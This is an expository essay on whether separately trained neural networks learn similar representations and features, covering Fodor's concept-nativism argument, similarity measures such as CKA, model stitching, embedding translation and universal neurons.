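# Do separately trained neural networks learn the same concepts, and what would that show about where concepts come from?

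## How could facts about neural networks bear on whether concepts are innate?

Concept nativism is the view that humans have some concepts innately rather than learning them from experience. The opposing view, concept empiricism, holds that concepts come from experience and a few general-purpose ways of learning from it. Philosophers have argued about this since at least Descartes and Locke in the seventeenth century. From the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky made it a scientific question as well by arguing that children could not master a language's grammar as they do without some innate knowledge of grammar.

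Artificial neural networks have recently given the two sides something new to argue about. A neural network is a computer program that gets better at a task by adjusting many numbers in response to data. Researchers who train several networks separately often find that the networks organise their inputs internally in much the same way. This might suggest that the data, or the world the data came from, is responsible. If data can lead a learner to particular ways of sorting things, perhaps a child need not be born with them either. Whether this argument works depends on what a concept is and on what exactly nativists claim.

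### Concepts and how a mind might get them

Most of the nativism debate treats concepts as mental representations that serve as the parts of thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes this as the default position in cognitive science. In an example from Laurence and Margolis's *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002), somebody who has the concept CHOCOLATE (written in capitals to distinguish the concept from the word and the food) can think about chocolate, want some, and go and get it. Some philosophers instead take a concept to be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from everything else and to draw inferences about cats. Others take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express. People who hold these views can usually rephrase a question about where concepts come from in their own terms.

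Some concepts are complex, meaning that they have other concepts as parts. HUGE PILE OF CHOCOLATE, for example, clearly contains HUGE and PILE. A primitive concept has no other concepts as parts, but it need not be crude or appear early in childhood, and it may have a complicated basis in the brain. Lexical concepts, roughly those that a single word expresses, such as DOG, CAUSE or CARBURETOR, are harder to classify. It is very difficult to say whether DOG has parts and, if so, what they are.

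A child presumably gets the concept DOG by learning it. She meets dogs, and what she observes gives her evidence about what DOG applies to. Learning in this sense is a rational process, and the requirement of evidence separates it from other ways of acquiring a concept. A person who got a concept from a pill, brain surgery or a blow to the head would have acquired it without learning it. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, trace this contrast to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, add the example of somebody who acquires SATURN the first time she sees a swan.

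Alternatively, the concept is innate, meaning that the child has it before experience, though it need not be usable at birth. As Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, some innate concepts may need a specific experience to trigger them. Fodor described triggering in terms from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, where a stimulus "releases" a built-in response. A triggering experience causes the concept to become available without being evidence for anything. Such a process is usually called "brute-causal".

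Fodor gave different answers at different times to whether a triggered concept is innate. In 1981 he counted it as innate, arguing that a creature's biology fixes in advance both which primitive concepts it could have and which stimuli will bring them out. At a symposium recorded in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker 2005), he said instead that "innate" and "learned" are not the only options, since a mind might acquire a concept without learning it, by triggering or imprinting. On both views triggering is not learning, which is the claim his main argument depends on.

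### Why Fodor thought that nobody learns a primitive concept

Fodor gave nativism its most extreme form. He began the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and took it to its full conclusion in a 1981 paper, "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy".

In a typical concept-learning experiment, an experimenter shows a subject a series of cards, asks her which are "flurg", a made-up word, and tells her after each answer whether she was right. A card with a green circle is flurg and a card with a red circle is not. She might first guess that the flurg things are the circles, find that this is wrong, and eventually settle on the green things. But to make that last guess, and to recognise the evidence for it, she must already be able to think of a card as green. Fodor concludes that she had the concept GREEN all along and has learned which of her concepts the experimenter had in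 mind.

Put generally, and with the 1981 steps added to those of 1975, the argument runs as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and to confirm one of them from experience.
2. The correct hypothesis has to express the content of the concept, that is, what the concept is about.
3. If the concept is complex, the learner can assemble the hypothesis from simpler concepts that she already has. If it is primitive there are no simpler concepts to use, so the hypothesis must contain the very concept she is supposed to be learning.
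4. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
5. Nearly all lexical concepts are primitive.
6. So nobody learns these lexical concepts, and they must be innate.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* gives two examples to illustrate step 3. Suppose that BACHELOR means unmarried adult male. A learner who already has the concepts UNMARRIED, ADULT and MALE can then test the hypothesis that BACHELOR applies to unmarried adult males without circularity. For RED, the best hypothesis she can form is that RED applies to red things, which already uses the concept RED.

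Fodor based step 1 on the contrast between learning a concept and getting one from a pill or a blow to the head. If experience has to supply evidence, the evidence must support something, and a hypothesis seemed to him the only candidate. He did not think anyone had another account on which acquiring a concept is rational.

The classical empiricists would have had no objection to steps 1 to 4. Fodor said at the symposium that empiricists from Locke onwards had thought it obvious that primitive concepts are unlearned. They thought the primitives were sensory concepts, such as RED, and that the mind built all other concepts from them. Rule and Piantadosi read the 1975 version mainly as an argument about expressive power, the range of thoughts a mind could in principle have. They compare learning to programming in Python, where nothing a programmer writes lets the language express something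 it could not express before. In the same way, a learner who only combines the concepts she has can never have a thought outside the range those concepts allow.

Step 5 makes the conclusion radical, and Fodor supported it with the long record of failed definitions. Definitions of the verb "to paint", for example, keep meeting new counterexamples as they are revised. Covering something with paint is not enough to count as painting it, because when a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, nobody has painted them. Requiring an agent does not fix the definition, since a person who kicks over a bucket of paint and ruins her shoes has not painted them. Requiring an intention to cover the surface also fails, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, yet he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling.

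Many psychologists had by then given up on definitions and proposed that concepts are prototypes, statistical summaries of a category's typical members. Fodor replied that prototypes do not combine the way concepts must. The typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so a learner could not work out the prototype for PET FISH from the prototypes for PET and FISH. Having rejected both definitions and prototypes, Fodor saw no other structure that a concept like DOG could have.

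Laurence and Margolis call the result radical concept nativism. By their estimate, an adult with a vocabulary of 60,000 words would have at least that many innate concepts, including CARBURETOR and MODEM, and the true figure would also have to include concepts for words that nobody has coined yet. Fodor ended the 1981 paper by admitting, "I am not convinced myself."

Fodor kept revising his view. By 1998 he worried that if experience is only a trigger, it's unclear why experiences of doorknobs, rather than of something else, should produce the concept DOORKNOB. An empiricist can say that experiences of doorknobs are the relevant evidence. Fodor's eventual reply was that being a doorknob just is being the kind of thing that minds like ours latch on to after encountering typical doorknobs. In 2008 he argued that complex concepts can't be learned either, but he no longer inferred that unlearned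 concepts are innate. On this account, a learner acquires a stereotype by ordinary statistical induction, and then a brain process that psychology cannot describe takes her from the stereotype to the concept.

### How a network learns, and what it starts with

At the 2005 symposium, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a network small enough to follow in detail. It covers eight things, including a canary, a robin, a pine and a rose, and four kinds of question about them, such as what a thing can do and what it has. The network consists of units, simple elements loosely modelled on neurons, each with a level of activity. Connections pass activity from one unit to the next, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. To see what the network predicts about canaries, the modellers switch on the unit for the canary and the unit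 for "can". Activity then spreads through the middle of the network to output units, which stand for properties like growing, flying and singing.

The weights start out as small random numbers, so at first the network gives nearly the same useless answer to every question. During training, the modellers compare the network's output with the right answer (a canary can grow, move, fly and sing), and a learning rule changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through all the items and questions, the network answers correctly without anyone having written a rule about birds into it. The systems behind today's chatbots and image recognisers are much larger, but they also learn by small corrections to their weights.

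A network's architecture is its layers of units, their sizes and how they connect. Its objective is the quantity that training minimises, which here is the gap between predicted and actual properties, and in a language model is typically the error in predicting the next word of a text. The seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random starting weights, and often the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed start from different weights. The architecture, starting weights, objective and learning rule make up the network's endowment, which is everything it has before experience. The parallel with a child's innate endowment is loose, but Rogers and McClelland drew it themselves. They said that the stability of their results depends on "innate starting parameters", and listed the architecture, the learning mechanism, the similarity of the starting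 representations, and the particular features that the input and output units allow the model to detect.

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that gives the activity of each unit in a layer when the network processes an input. These numbers can serve as coordinates, so the distance between two inputs can be measured. In the trained model, the robin is close to the canary. The two fish are farther from the birds, but closer to them than any of the plants are. In a language model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, the representation of "dog" is relatively close to those of "pet", "bark" and "furry", and farther from that of "molasses". The overall pattern of these distances is the network's similarity structure.

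Rogers and McClelland also followed how this structure develops. Because the starting weights are small, the network represents all eight items almost identically at first. It separates the animals from the plants, then the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and finally the individual species. Early on, anything the network learns about the canary also affects its predictions for the other items. This does no harm for growing, which all eight items do, but if the network learns that the canary can move, it has to unlearn this for the pine. Once it represents the animals as slightly more similar to one another than to the plants, learning that one animal can move mostly affects its predictions for the other animals, and properties that also divide animals from plants become easy to learn.

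Rule and Piantadosi think that Fodor's argument applies even to a learner of this kind, which does not seem to frame hypotheses. An architecture defines a space of possible weight settings, each setting amounts to a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to answers, and training only selects among settings that were available from the start. But the space is vast, and we cannot tell from the architecture alone where in it a given network will finish. Something has to account for where it finishes, which is why comparisons between networks bear on the question of where concepts come from.

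### The argument from convergence

Separately trained networks converge when they come to have similar representations. The argument from convergence to a conclusion about concepts has four premises.

1. Separately trained networks come to represent things alike.
2. The data, and not the networks' endowment, explain the likeness.
3. The structure of the data is the structure of the world.
4. What the networks share are concepts.

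Therefore the world, through the data, fixes the concepts that a learner comes to have.

Premise 1 concerns what researchers find when they compare networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists reports of similar representations in networks with different random starting weights, widths and architectures. It also lists reports of similar representations in networks trained on different collections of images, with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

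The networks might still be alike simply because engineers build many of them to similar designs and train them by similar methods. Premise 2 rules this out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* raises the possibility that, if the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, people who study networks are really studying the data and the processes that generate it.

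A network has no contact with dogs, only with files of photographs and sentences that people produced. Premise 3 connects those files to the world. Its best-known source is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". This model is a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, that is, of how likely different combinations of events are. An image and a caption record some of those events in different ways. The paper's title alludes to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of objects. Huh and colleagues relate their proposal to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories are getting closer to the truth.

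Two networks trained on the same dataset may agree only because both have learned its quirks. Agreement between networks trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have captured something about the world the data came from. According to Quanta Magazine, agreement between a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would be stronger evidence still.

Premise 4 takes the argument from lists of numbers to concepts. People who write about networks often make this move without remark, partly because "concept" has a loose sense as well as a strict one. Rogers and McClelland used the loose sense, in which a concept is a structure in a learner's knowledge that lets the learner generalise across a set of different things. To support their claim that a network can acquire one, they ran a second simulation, in which the network learned about four families of eight items. The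 families had no properties in common, but the pattern of similarities inside each was the same. The network came to group items from different families by the role each played in its own family, although nothing in the inputs or outputs marked that resemblance. Fodor's sense is stricter, because he takes a concept to be a constituent of thoughts that has content and combines with other concepts, which requires much more than supporting generalisation. "Representation" also has two senses. In machine learning it need only be a list of numbers, while in philosophy a representation is about something, and some fact must make it about that thing and not another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic representation hypothesis has no adequate criterion for what fixes this content.

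The four-premise argument is a reconstruction. The machine-learning papers argue for parts of it, mostly premise 1 and some version of 2 or 3, and seldom mention nativism. Philosophers have made the connection more readily. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner notes that people already class deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as empiricist, meaning that it favours nurture over nature, and argues that its achievements vindicate a moderate empiricism. Unlike the convergence argument, Buckner's relies on what networks can do rather than on what separately trained networks have in common.

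Nativists have also argued from agreement between learners. Every child hears a different sample of her language, and each sample is compatible with many different grammars, yet children arrive at the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012), Chomsky argues that this would be hard to understand unless children had prior information that steered them there. People who cite convergence between networks against nativism reason in much the same way, since they too explain the agreement by something the learners have in common. Chomsky points to the endowment children share as humans, because the data they learn from differ. Networks can differ in their random seeds, and sometimes in their architectures and objectives, while learning from the same data, or at least from data about the same world. How much any case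 of convergence counts against nativism therefore depends on what the researchers varied between their networks and what they kept the same.

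## How can one tell whether two networks represent things alike?

The first premise of the convergence argument is that separately trained networks come to represent things alike. Whether they do depends on how researchers measure likeness, and there are two kinds of test. One compares the networks' similarity structures by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. The other feeds one network's representations into a second network and checks whether the second can still perform its task. The two kinds of test can disagree, and a high score on either is easy to misread.

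### Why neurons cannot be compared one by one

The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so one cannot compare two networks by showing them the same pictures and matching the first neuron of a layer in one with the first neuron of that layer in the other. If somebody swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before, but its first neuron now responds to whatever its second neuron used to respond to. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that there is "no natural correspondence" between the hidden neurons of different networks.

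Pairing up neurons that behave alike, regardless of how they are numbered, helps only a little, because two networks can spread the same information over their neurons in different mixtures. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues explain why in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). A layer's activities X are multiplied by a matrix of weights W to produce the input to the next layer. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, the next layer receives the same input, since (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. But each neuron's activity in the new version may be a mixture of the activities of all the neurons in the old one.

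Comparing raw activities neuron by neuron can hide a similarity between two networks. Suppose network A has two neurons, whose activities are (2, 1) for a canary and (1, 2) for a robin, and in network B the activities are (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The second neuron is more active for the robin in A and for the canary in B. But B's points are A's points rotated by 90 degrees, so the canary is just as far from the robin in both. Something similar happens in real networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) trained from different seeds compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation.

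A measure of likeness should give the same score however the neurons are numbered or the activation space is rotated, and even if one network's activities are all three times as large as the other's. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should not also be unaffected by every invertible linear transformation. Such a measure can't distinguish between representations in layers with at least as many neurons as there are test items, which are common. It would also discard information about how much a representation varies in each direction. Networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on the directions in which their representations vary most, and the distances between items depend mainly on those directions.

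### Comparing similarity structures

One way round the problem is to compare the items with one another inside each network, and only then to compare the networks. Let f(i) be the list of numbers that a network assigns to item i. The kernel of the network is the table of inner products

K(i, j) = f(i) · f(j),

where the inner product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For the canary and the robin it is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 in network A and (−1)×(−2) + 2×1 = 4 in network B, so the rotation has dropped out. With n items the table always has n rows and n columns, however many neurons the network has. That makes it possible to compare networks of different sizes, and even, as Huh and colleagues do, a network that takes pictures with one that takes text. For that comparison item i is a picture in one table and its caption in the other.

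Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, turns two such tables into a single score. We first subtract from each neuron's activities their average over all the items. We then compute the tables K and L for the two networks and take

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² ),

with each sum running over all pairs of items. This treats each table as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and its minimum is 0. It does not change if we renumber or rotate the neurons, multiply all the activities by one factor, or shift every representation by the same amount. It does change if we stretch some directions more than others.

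To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression did so 45.4% of the time, and several measures based on canonical correlation, an older statistical technique, did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. This is good evidence that CKA measures something real about how these networks process pictures, but it doesn't tell us how similar two layers with a score of 0.8 are. The similarity was also confined to a small part of each layer. Near the output, the networks agreed in only about ten dimensions, which is the number of classes.

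CKA can also be low for networks that share a great deal. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that it is sensitive to duplicated and redundant features. If a network contains two copies of a neuron, the second adds no information, but whatever the neuron responds to counts twice in every inner product. Huh and colleagues objected that CKA uses every pair of items, including pairs of unrelated items, and they doubted that it matters whether two networks agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. When they tried CKA on their own collection of networks, they found only a weak trend towards alignment.

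They used a mutual nearest-neighbour score instead. For each item, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network, count how many items appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all items. The following made-up example has five items and k = 2. To keep it simple, each network places the items on a circle, so a single angle describes each item's representation completely, and items at similar angles have a large inner product.

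| Item | Angle in A | Angle in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Overlap ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0° | 0° | robin, salmon | robin, rose | 0.5 |
| Robin | 10° | 20° | canary, salmon | canary, rose | 0.5 |
| Salmon | 40° | 90° | robin, canary | pine, rose | 0 |
| Rose | 90° | 50° | pine, salmon | robin, salmon | 0.5 |
| Pine | 105° | 120° | rose, salmon | salmon, rose | 1 |

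The score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.5, which is exactly what we should expect from two networks with nothing in common. Each item has n − 1 = 4 possible neighbours. If B's two neighbours were chosen at random, each neighbour on A's list would have a 2 in 4 chance of being among them. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1). Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and about a thousand items. With n = 1,024, chance gives 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so even a score of 0.1 is ten times the score expected from unrelated networks.

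The nearest-neighbour score is less strict than CKA. Like CKA, it stays the same under rotation, renumbering and (because researchers usually normalise the representations first) uniform scaling. It is also unaffected by any other change that leaves each item with the same k neighbours. In the example, salmon and rose swap places on the pine's two lists, but the pine still gets the maximum score. Two networks could score 1 while arranging their distant items quite differently.

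How similar an item is to its nearest neighbours depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that in a small collection even the nearest neighbours of an item may not be very similar to it. Two networks may then agree on the neighbours because there are so few candidates. With a million items, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may all be cars in the same pose, and the networks have to agree on much finer distinctions to get the same score. As k approaches the size of the collection, the score approaches 1 for any two networks.

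The choice of measure can affect the answer. Among 78 vision networks, Huh and colleagues found that most of the measures they tried correlated highly with one another. The choice mattered more when they compared vision networks with language networks. For that comparison, they built a version of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbours. The trend towards alignment became clearer as they narrowed the neighbourhood and less conclusive as they widened it towards ordinary CKA. They chose the nearest-neighbour score after CKA had given a weak result, which is a reason for some caution. But the size of the networks can also inflate CKA scores.

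### Putting one network's representations into another

Model stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's representations, which it might not be able to do even if the two arrange their inputs alike. Researchers join the first layers of one trained network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver, with a simple new layer called the stitch. They train only the stitch, which is usually limited to a linear map plus a constant so that it cannot do much computation itself. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver did by itself, they count the two networks as compatible at that layer.

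Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. According to Huh and colleagues, they joined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revived the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), arguing that it reveals aspects of representations that CKA cannot. They were able to join networks that had learned from human labels to networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures. They used the name "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families, for the possibility that all successful networks represent the world in roughly the same way. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues found in *Similarity and Matching of Neural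 Network Representations* (2021) that a single stitch could match networks of the same design trained from different seeds with surprisingly high accuracy.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the alignment of two networks' kernels can be used to bound the error of the stitched network, so stitching should work if the similarity structures agree well enough. Early evidence suggested that the reverse inference, from successful stitching to shared information, is unsafe. In *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues could sometimes feed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy, although the two layers should be doing quite different work.

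### Stitching networks that have nothing in common

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue that the backward inference fails. They trained two networks on images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One, the receiver, learned to recognise the digit when the colour was random, so it had to rely on shape. The other, the sender, learned to recognise the colour when the digit was random. They then stitched the two together using images in which each digit always had its own background colour (every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on). The combined network did better than the receiver alone at every layer they tried. By the usual standard the two networks were compatible, although one had learned about shape and the other about colour.

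A sender trained on colour might still let some information about shape through, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. The sender was given only plain coloured images, the receiver had been trained on grey digits, and the stitch was trained and tested on plain colours. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits. They then replaced the sender with ten random lists of numbers, one for each class, added noise to produce thousands of variations on each, and stitched these into the receiver. The receiver classified these successfully too. In a network trained on ImageNet, stitching in clusters of noise failed at the two earliest points but gave at least 96% accuracy at all the later ones, higher than the network's 76% on real photographs.

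Their explanation is that stitching mainly requires the sender's representations to fall into well-separated clusters. The training labels determine which cluster the stitch matches to each of the receiver's classes, and the stitch can learn almost any pairing. They stitched a network to itself so that it classified each digit as the next one up. As the explanation predicts, accuracy fell when they added more noise to the artificial clusters and these began to overlap.

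Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments without digits depart from ordinary stitching, because the stitch learns a task that the receiver never had. Their first experiment uses ordinary stitching and is enough to make the point. Stitching does not always work. By their stricter criterion, they could not stitch a network trained on pictures with misleading textures into a standard ImageNet network, and a network trained on photographs fitted into one trained on birdsong only close to the output. But failures are also hard to interpret, because there may be a good stitch that training did not find.

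The same difficulty can affect measures of similarity structure. In 2022 work cited by Smith and colleagues, Marin Dujmović and others built artificial datasets on which a standard comparison of similarity structures could not distinguish networks that relied on different features. This could happen if every 0 were red and every 1 were green. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would then group the images the same way, and a measure based only on which of those images are close together could not tell the networks apart.

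One possible remedy, called direct matching, is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's internal representation, not just the right answers. Balogh and Jelasity examine it in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). But direct matching is not enough. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on photographs with an added coloured pixel that gave away the class, and a receiver on ordinary photographs. In the deeper layers, direct matching also made the two networks look similar.

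Athanasiadis and colleagues changed the images used to train the stitch. For each photograph, say of a cat, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the sender represented the noise almost exactly as it represented the cat. The receiver should also respond to the altered noise as it would to the cat if it depends on the same cues as the sender, but not otherwise. They trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to these images and then tested it on real photographs. For the sender that relied on the coloured pixel, agreement with the receiver now fell to chance. It fell much less for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its seed. So an exchange test can detect a difference in cues, although their experiments cover only image classifiers.

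### Translating between networks without a dictionary

Another way to answer the objection is to withhold the labels that let a stitch pair up clusters arbitrarily. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that certain language networks produce to represent whole passages. They took embeddings of a million passages from one network and embeddings of a million different passages from another, so their program, vec2vec, had no matched pairs to learn from.

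The program learns to translate by meeting several requirements at once. Its translations must be hard for a second program to distinguish from genuine embeddings of the target network. An embedding translated into the other network's space and back must end up close to where it started. Translation must also preserve the similarities between passages. These requirements constrain the overall shape of the cloud of embeddings. If the two clouds had unrelated shapes, or were so regular that many alignments fitted equally well, the program could not find the right one.

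Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on all twenty directions of translation among five networks, using passages it had not been trained on. They compared each translated embedding with 8,192 genuine embeddings from the target network. The closest one was the embedding of the same passage between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction.

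Six of those twenty results show little, because three of the networks were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation. For networks not built on the same earlier one, untranslated embeddings did no better than random guessing, but vec2vec found the right passage at least 82% of the time. Training was unstable, though, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

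This answers much of Smith and colleagues' objection. A program that had learned only to match topics would land among passages on the right topic, but it would seldom pick the right one out of thousands. The result doesn't rule out that the networks rely on different cues that happen to occur together in the passages used, which came from questions and Wikipedia answers. The results on other kinds of text are mixed. For most pairs of networks, translation worked nearly as well on tweets. On hospital records, translation between networks with different foundations found the right record only 1% to 60% of the time. The average cosine similarity hardly fell, so the translations seem to have landed in roughly the right region but were too imprecise to tell one patient's record from another's. Translation to and from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text together, was also weaker, with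 success rates from 0% to 72%.

### Transferring a fact from one language model to another

Vec2vec's translations come close to the target network's embeddings, but this doesn't show whether a network could use them in its own processing. *Plato’s Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on twelve language models from eight families, each with between 1.5 and 27 billion adjustable numbers. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", one model, the recipient, answers "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues ran a second model, the donor, on a text about France and copied its internal representation at the word "France". They transformed this representation and used it to replace the recipient's own representation at "Germany". If the transfer works, the recipient answers "Paris".

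The transformation is very restricted. If z is the donor's representation, the recipient gets

m_B + s R (z − m_A),

where m_A and m_B are the two models' average representations, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a single number that adjusts the overall scale. They calculated R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, without any further training. They then tested the result on subjects that had played no part in the calculation. The full collection held 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors.

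Across twenty pairs of models, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases (range 34% to 46%). To estimate the highest rate one could expect, Cheng and colleagues also swapped representations within the recipient, for example replacing its representation of Germany with its own representation of France. This produced the intended answer, such as "Paris", in only 55% of cases, so the donor's representations worked about three quarters as often as the recipient's own. Control transformations, including random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled facts, never exceeded 2.2%.

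More flexible transformations rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which can stretch and mix directions freely, beat it for one pair of models and did worse for eleven. This links the exchange test to the comparison of kernels, because rotation, uniform scaling and shifts are exactly the changes that leave CKA the same. If these are enough to map one model's representations onto another's, the two models' similarity structures for these subjects must be close, at least in the respects that matter for recalling the facts. Cheng and colleagues also found that mapping from one model to a third through a second kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy, which would be surprising if each pair of models were similar in a different way.

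Smith and colleagues' explanation does not fit this result well. A stitch can learn to send each of ten clusters to one of ten labels, but such a list of pairings would not help with a country or book missing from the fitting data. A rotation also cannot rearrange clusters freely, because it preserves the distances between them. However, the test favoured agreement in one way, because Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models in each pair already recalled, which left out many of the cases where the models might differ most.

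Cheng and colleagues adopt an account of factual recall in which a model's early and middle layers build a "key" for the subject, and later layers use the key to look up the answer in the model's weights. They transferred only the key, so on this account a recipient that answers "Paris" is using what it had itself learned about France, rather than a fact supplied by the donor. In another experiment, a donor's key recovered 18% of the facts that a recipient had stored but could not recall with its own key.

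## Do networks with different starting points learn the same features?

Looking for shared features tests the argument from convergence more directly than comparing similarity structures does, because the argument is about concepts, and a shared similarity structure doesn't show which properties two networks represent. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations, responds to. Researchers have mostly looked for shared features in networks that take the same kind of data, often ones that differ only in their random seed.

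### Neurons with and without a counterpart

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Each classified about 58.7% of the test images correctly. They then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activity correlated best with it across the test images. They called it "convergent learning" when separately trained networks learn the same features, either neuron by neuron or in small groups of neurons.

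Some neurons had almost perfect counterparts, and others had none. The share of neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

A neuron may lack a match because the other network never learned its feature, or because the other network spreads that feature over several neurons. Li and colleagues give the example of one network using six neurons to represent the variety of human faces and another using five, so a one-to-one pairing leaves one neuron unmatched. To test this, they tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. In the first two layers, a handful of neurons predicted it nearly as well as the whole layer did. They concluded that small groups of neurons in the two networks represent the same information but divide it differently among their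 neurons. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor however many neurons they used, and they could not say why.

### Curve detectors

Correlated activity is weak evidence that two neurons detect the same thing. A neuron that responds to fur and one that responds to the shape of a dog's body will be active for many of the same photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Zoom In*. They wanted researchers to establish what feature a neuron responds to before looking for that feature in other networks. They also proposed universality, the general claim that similar features, and similar connections between them, form across neural networks and tasks.

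Olah and colleagues' main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved line or edge at a particular orientation. Curve detectors come in families that together cover every orientation. When the researchers adjusted an image to make one of these neurons as active as possible, the image filled with curves. When they gradually rotated a picture that activated one detector, that detector stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. They also worked out from the weights how the network detected curves, and when they set weights by hand to use the same method, the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

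Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four well-known image networks with different architectures, and found the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This is good evidence that different networks learn curve detectors, but they called their evidence for universality in general anecdotal, since it rested on a couple of low-level features. Almost any network that has to find the outlines of objects could use a curve detector, so finding one in many networks is little evidence about whether they would also share concepts like DOG or CARBURETOR.

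They also found many neurons that do not stand for any single property. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no visual feature that would explain the response. They called such neurons polysemantic and suggested that networks mix features to fit more of them into a limited number of neurons. This is known as superposition.

### Universal neurons in language models

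In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how many neurons recur across five copies of GPT-2 medium (a small language model by current standards) that differed only in their seed. They ran each copy on 100 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). For every neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, averaged these correlations, and subtracted the average they got after randomly rotating the other copies' layers. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

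Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, a little over 1%, passed the threshold of 0.5. The figure was similar for another small model, Pythia-160M, and 4.16% for GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the threshold is arbitrary. However, the networks they compared had the same architecture and training text, which should favour agreement, so networks that differ in more ways would presumably have even fewer neurons in common.

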